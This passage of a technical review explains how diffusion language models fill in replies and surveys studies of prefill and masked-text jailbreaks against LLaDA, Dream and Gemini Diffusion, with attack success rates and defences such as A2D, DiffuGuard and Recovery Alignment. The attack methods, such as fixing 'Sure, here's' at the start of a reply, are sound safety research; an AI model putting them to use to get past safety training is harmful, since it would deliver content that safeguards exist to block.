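2. The model predicts a token for every blank at once, drawing on the request and on any filled positions to the left or right.
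3. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and turns the others back into blanks.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no blanks remain.

Many systems also divide the reply into blocks, for example four blocks of 32 tokens, and finish each block before starting the next.

Suppose a model is asked "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and its reply has six positions, including one for the full stop. Without interference, the model would write "The sun is much bigger." Instead, someone fills the first two positions with "The moon", and the software keeps two predictions per pass. The probabilities in this example are invented.

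| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The | moon | blank | blank | blank | blank |
| Predictions, pass 1 | | | is (0.75) | much (0.40) | bigger (0.80) | . (0.95) |
| Kept after pass 1 | The | moon | blank | blank | bigger | . |
| Predictions, pass 2 | | | is (0.97) | not (0.60) | | |
| Kept after pass 2 | The | moon | is | not | bigger | . |

On the first pass, the model predicts each blank without knowing what will fill the others. Once "bigger" is in place, "much" would make the sentence false, so "not" becomes the better choice. The model has compensated for the opening without changing it, as a causal model does when it writes "However". A weaker model might have kept "much" and given the wrong answer. In both cases "moon" stays, although changing it to "sun" would have been the simplest correction.

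Researchers often call step 3 "remasking", which makes the procedure sound more flexible than it is. The software discards predictions from the current pass but never changes a position it filled on an earlier pass. Tarım and Onan say that diffusion models can revise earlier words, but under the standard sampler this is true only of predictions the software has not yet kept.

### What changes at the opening between passes

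Although the word "moon" never changes, its hidden state does, because on the second pass it can draw on "bigger" and the full stop.

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) measured how much these states change in LLaDA. They scored the hidden states by how closely they pointed in a direction associated with harm, then tracked the tokens that scored above the threshold for harmless text when the sampler kept them. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens were still above the threshold after 32 steps and 72% after 96. In failed attacks, the figures were 64% and 60%.

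Lee and colleagues conclude that harmful signals mostly persist, and the results support this. But the sampler could not change any of these tokens, so wherever a score fell below the threshold, bidirectional attention to the surrounding text must have changed how the model represented the same word. This can help the model choose better words for the remaining blanks, although the opening itself stays in the text.

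### Samplers that can change a filled position

A model can revise an injected opening only if it scores the injected words as wrong, its generation procedure lets it change them, and the operator does not keep them fixed.

The standard sampler does not permit the change. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, trace this to the process that the models learn to reverse. That process hides tokens but never swaps one for another, so running it backwards only fills blanks. Let α be the expected share of filled positions now and α′ the share after the next step. The chance that a blank gets filled is

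(α′ − α) / (1 − α)

and a filled position keeps its token with probability 1. If half the positions are filled and the next step calls for 60%, each blank has a 20% chance of being filled.

Their alternative, ReMDM, gives each filled position a probability σ of becoming blank again. To stay on schedule, the blanks must then fill faster, with probability

(α′ − (1 − σ)α) / (1 − α)

With σ at 0.1, a tenth of the filled positions reopen and 30% of the blanks fill, so the expected share of positions filled is still 60%. ReMDM works with existing models without retraining. It can fix errors that come from choosing several words at once. For example, a model choosing between "They sell" and "She sells" may produce "She sell", and reopening one of the words lets the model choose it again with the other in place.

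One version of ReMDM is more likely to reopen a token if the model gave it a low probability when choosing it. An injected token has no recorded probability because the model never chose it, so the software would have to calculate a score for it separately.

A newer model can replace a token directly, without first turning it into a blank. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, describe models with 16 and 100 billion parameters that edit a filled position when two conditions hold:

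- the model's most likely token for that position differs from the current one; and
- the probability of that token exceeds a set threshold.

With a threshold of 0.9, the software would replace "moon" if the model gave "sun" a probability of 0.92 at position 2, but not if the probability were 0.85.

Editing also makes the model faster, because the software can accept less certain predictions and correct them later. In its fast mode, the larger LLaDA2.1 fills an average of 5.9 tokens per pass, while its predecessor fills 3.1, and their average scores on ordinary benchmarks are almost the same.

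In its basic setting, LLaDA2.1 edits only the current block, so it cannot revise an injected opening once it has finished the first block. An extension called Multiple Block Editing lets the model edit earlier blocks after writing later ones, but makes generation modestly slower.

### Whether the model would score the opening as wrong

A model that can reopen a position may still choose the same word again. Suppose "moon" was injected at position 2, and the sampler reopens that position after the model has written "The moon is not bigger." The model will probably choose "moon" again because it wrote the rest of the reply to fit that word. An injected "Sure" could persist in the same way, since it is a very natural first word for a reply that goes on to help.

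A method called PRISM tries to identify tokens that need changing. As *NAVIRA* (2026) explains, it adds a small component to a diffusion model that estimates

P(the correct token at position i is y(i) | all the other text, with position i blank)

Its training labels record whether a predicted token matches the original text. A low score therefore means a word fits badly with its surroundings. An opening that agrees to a request fits well with a compliant answer, even if the model should have refused.

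LLaDA2.1's training has a similar limitation. The model learned to edit by restoring text in which some tokens had been replaced with random ones. An injected agreement is fluent, and fluent errors can be harder to catch. For example, the small causal model Reviser was much less likely to delete a plausible wrong word than a random one. To revise an injected agreement reliably, a model would probably need training examples in which the agreement itself is the mistake.

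There appear to be no published tests of ReMDM or LLaDA2.1 against injected openings, so none of this has direct experimental support yet. The ReMDM experiments cover text quality, images and molecule design, and LLaDA2.1's 33 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following.

### Who controls the sampler

Anyone who runs a diffusion model on their own machine can hold an injected opening fixed on every pass, either by excluding those positions from editing or by restoring the words whenever the model changes them. The opening then stays in place however strongly the model prefers other words. Training can still affect what the model writes in the blanks, but like a causal model, it can refuse only later in the reply.

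A company that hosts the model could let it revise an injected opening, but many customers supply text that they want the model to keep. A developer who starts a reply with a brace to get JSON wants the brace kept, and someone who asks a diffusion model to complete a form wants the printed parts left unchanged. The company would have to decide which supplied text the model may change, perhaps by allowing edits only when a safety check fails.

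### Injected openings in tests

Singh, who claimed that causal attention prevents reconsideration, also observed that diffusion models could in principle override an injected opening but did not in practice. However, Singh also says that the standard sampler never re-evaluates a token it has kept. With this sampler, the models could not replace the opening, so the result shows only that they usually failed to refuse in the remaining positions.

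Other tests also found that injected openings are effective. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, sent harmful requests from the HarmBench collection to three diffusion models, with and without a prefill:

| Model | Direct request | With a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6% | 69.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7% | 67.7% |
| Dream | 0.2% | 64.0% |

Dream shows the same wide gap as recent causal models.

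Li and colleagues raised the attack success rate on LLaDA by 76.9 percentage points by fixing the first words of its reply as "Sure, here's". For requests disguised to get past safety training, fixing the first word as "Sorry" lowered the success rate by 24.3 points. In a further test with 64 steps, they always inserted "Sorry" in the first position, and it helped more when they inserted it at an earlier step.

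Timing matters so much because every kept token influences all later choices. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) measured this by keeping tokens from a harmful reply at random positions and letting the model fill in the rest of 128 positions. With one token kept, LLaDA's rate of harmful replies rose from 2% to 17.3%, averaged over three runs. The rate was 44% with about four tokens and 88.7% with about 16.

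The tokens in that experiment did not have to be at the start, because a diffusion model accepts fixed text in the middle or at the end of its reply, with blanks around it, as well as the injected prefix that a causal model accepts. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Devil behind the mask* that existing safety training does not protect against prompts that mix text and blanks.

Jeung and colleagues suggest that the underlying weakness is a version of shallow alignment. They repeated Qi and colleagues' comparison of safety-trained and base models, using LLaDA and 150 harmful requests. Again the two models differed most in their first few predictions and much less afterwards. This held whether LLaDA filled the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. In a diffusion model, then, "shallow" refers to the first tokens the model fills in, wherever they are in the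 reply.

### Evidence that diffusion models resist some attacks

Some attacks designed for causal models work less well on diffusion models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG, which searches for an optimised suffix, succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA-1.5 on the JailbreakBench requests, compared with about 50% against Llama-3-8B in earlier work. Three other attacks, which rewrite the request, also succeeded less often on diffusion models than on GPT-4o. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that attacks built for causal models transfer weakly and unevenly.

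He and colleagues noticed that words such as "Sure" could appear in the early steps and give way to a refusal later. They propose that each step moves the reply closer to safety. Let D be the probability that the reply is unsafe at a given step. If every step multiplies D by at most some number c below 1, then after n steps

final D ≤ starting D × cⁿ

With a starting value of 0.9, c at 0.9 and 30 steps, the final value would be at most 0.04.

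The formula is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that D shrinks at every step. To test this assumption, He and colleagues sampled replies at each step and counted those containing refusal phrases. D fell under several attacks, but it stayed high throughout one existing attack, which succeeded on about 64% of requests to LLaDA-1.5. The team also got past the safeguards of Gemini Diffusion, a Google model whose weights are not public, using only prompts.

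The argument is even weaker for an injected opening. A "Sure" that disappears under the standard sampler was presumably a prediction that the software had not kept, whereas an injected "Sure" already fills its position and cannot disappear in this way.

GCG's success rate may also be low because the attack was poorly suited to the model. Yamabe and Sakuma tested a conventional version of GCG on LLaDA-1.5 and got a 12.5% success rate, close to He and colleagues' figure. When they adapted the search to the way diffusion models write, it succeeded 49.5% of the time, about the same as the figure for Llama-3-8B. Diffusion models seem to resist attacks that nobody has adapted to them, but this is much weaker than a general safety advantage.

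### Training diffusion models to recover

Yamabe and Sakuma's defence, Recovery Alignment, trains a diffusion model on replies that already contain harmful tokens. The model fills in the remaining positions, and a separate reward model scores the finished text for safety and usefulness. Training starts with few harmful tokens and gradually adds more, because a model given too many at first struggles to produce any safe reply to learn from. The method resembles RECAP, which trains reasoning models to recover from flawed reasoning.

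The table gives LLaDA's attack success rates. The middle column shows the same kind of training with every reply starting blank.

| Harmful tokens in place (about) | Original | Trained from blank replies | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

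The comparison is good evidence that practice at recovering matters, since the reward and the training method were the same in both columns. But with about a quarter of the reply fixed as harmful text, the model still failed half the time. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that a safe reply is practically impossible at that point because too many words are already in place. Under the standard sampler, even a well-trained model can't change those words and can only fill in the rest.

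Recovery Alignment left LLaDA's average score on eleven ability benchmarks almost unchanged, but its score on one programming test fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. Those benchmarks do not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains the model to stop instead of writing a refusal. The software blanks out random parts of a harmful reply, and the model learns to fill every blank with an end-of-text marker. If a bread recipe were harmful, the model would learn to turn "Mix the [blank] with warm [blank]" into "Mix the [end] with warm [end]". On harmless replies, the model learns to restore the original words.

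They compared A2D with refusal training and with preference training, which teaches a model to favour safer replies. These are the success rates for prefilling:

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 69.6% | 65.8% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 67.7% | 66.0% | 57.3% | 3.8% |
| Dream | 64.0% | 34.4% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

Preference training did surprisingly well on two of the models, considering that it was not designed for this attack, and A2D worked on all three. However, A2D does not revise the opening. In one of the paper's examples, the reply repeats an agreement that the request asked for, and the model then fills the remaining positions with end markers, so the user sees an offer of help followed by nothing.

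A2D's effect on harmless requests was mixed. It caused no false refusals on XSTest. On 70 longer prompts of the same kind, LLaDA's rate of helpful answers fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. The prefilling test inserts the attacker's text before the first pass, so it does not cover an attacker who interferes with the reply between passes.

The software can also use the probability of the end marker to decide when to refuse. If that probability exceeds 0.9 at the first blank on the first step, the software can stop without writing anything. On LLaDA-1.5, this made refusals six times faster but wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest questions.

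### Defences that reopen what the model has written

Other defences leave the weights alone and change the sampler. DiffuGuard, Li and colleagues' method, does this in two ways. The first addresses a problem they found with disguised harmful requests, where words of refusal and words of compliance can both have high probabilities at different positions on the same pass. The standard sampler keeps whichever are most probable, which can eliminate the refusal. DiffuGuard adds some randomness to the choice:

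score = (1 − a) × confidence + a × random number between 0 and 1

When a is 0.3, a compliant word with a confidence of 0.9 scores between 0.63 and 0.93, and a refusal word with a confidence of 0.6 scores between 0.42 and 0.72, so the refusal word sometimes scores higher. The value of a falls steadily to zero by the last step. Fully random choices would be slightly safer but would damage the text. They lowered LLaDA's score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.7% to 63.9%, while DiffuGuard lowered it to 71.7%.

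The second part of DiffuGuard is closer to real revision. It compares the model's hidden states for the harmful request alone with those for the full input, including any text the attacker has added. If the two differ too much, it reopens a random selection of positions in the first block and has the model fill them again, setting the score of each position's previous token to minus infinity so that the model can't choose it again there.

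In the moon example, reopening position 2 and banning "moon" would leave "sun" as the obvious choice, even though the rest of the sentence already fit "moon". The ban covers only the exact token, so a model could still replace "Sure" with "Certainly". DiffuGuard also does not change prompt tokens, so it can remove an injected opening only if the software treats the opening as part of the reply.

Across four models and six kinds of attack, DiffuGuard lowered the average success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper's headline figure of 14.7% was measured with a safety instruction added to the system prompt. Against Wen and colleagues' attack on LLaDA, DiffuGuard alone reduced the success rate from 98.7% to 51.9%. Without remasking, which reopens positions, the rate was 98.1%, so remasking provided nearly all of the protection against fixed text.

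Lee and colleagues' defence combines remasking with steering, which means adding a direction to the model's hidden states to make safe replies more likely. At each step, the software calculates a harm score s from the tokens already in place and sets the strength of the steering to

g = (s − τ) / δ, limited to between 0 and 1

Steering begins when the score passes τ and reaches full strength at τ + δ. If τ is 2 and δ is 4, a score of 3 gives a quarter of the full strength, and any score of 6 or more gives all of it. The steering affects only the blanks. A fixed strength would be too weak at some steps or too strong at others, because the signs of harm grow as the model fills in the reply.

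After the first block, a small classifier checks the hidden states for signs of an unsafe reply. If it finds them, the software blanks out the generated tokens in that block and 80% of the prompt, and the model fills them in again under steering. This removes much of the attacker's text, but also most of the user's request, so a false alarm could leave the model answering a different question.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with DiffuGuard on JailbreakBench:

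| Model and attack | No defence | DiffuGuard | Steering and remasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, fixed prefix | 32.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| LLaDA, Wen and colleagues' attack | 85.5% | 76.5% | 63.4% |
| Dream, fixed prefix | 0.0% | 35.4% | 0.2% |
| Dream, Wen and colleagues' attack | 35.8% | 56.7% | 36.0% |

The "prefix" in this test may have been part of the request instead of the reply, so the 0.7% may not show a nearly complete defence against injected openings. Dream's 0.0% without any defence makes a prefix in the request more likely, because Jeung and colleagues' prefills succeeded against the same model 64% of the time. The defence's results are much weaker against Wen and colleagues' attack, which certainly places text among the blanks.

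The two papers also report opposite effects for DiffuGuard. Li and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of Wen and colleagues' attack on Dream from 99.2% to 6.9%, while Lee and colleagues found that it raised the rate from 35.8% to 56.7%. The two teams used different requests and judges, and each was testing its own method against others. Even without a defence, their success rates for this attack on Dream differ by more than 60 percentage points, so neither paper is a reliable guide to how well DiffuGuard would protect Dream under other conditions.
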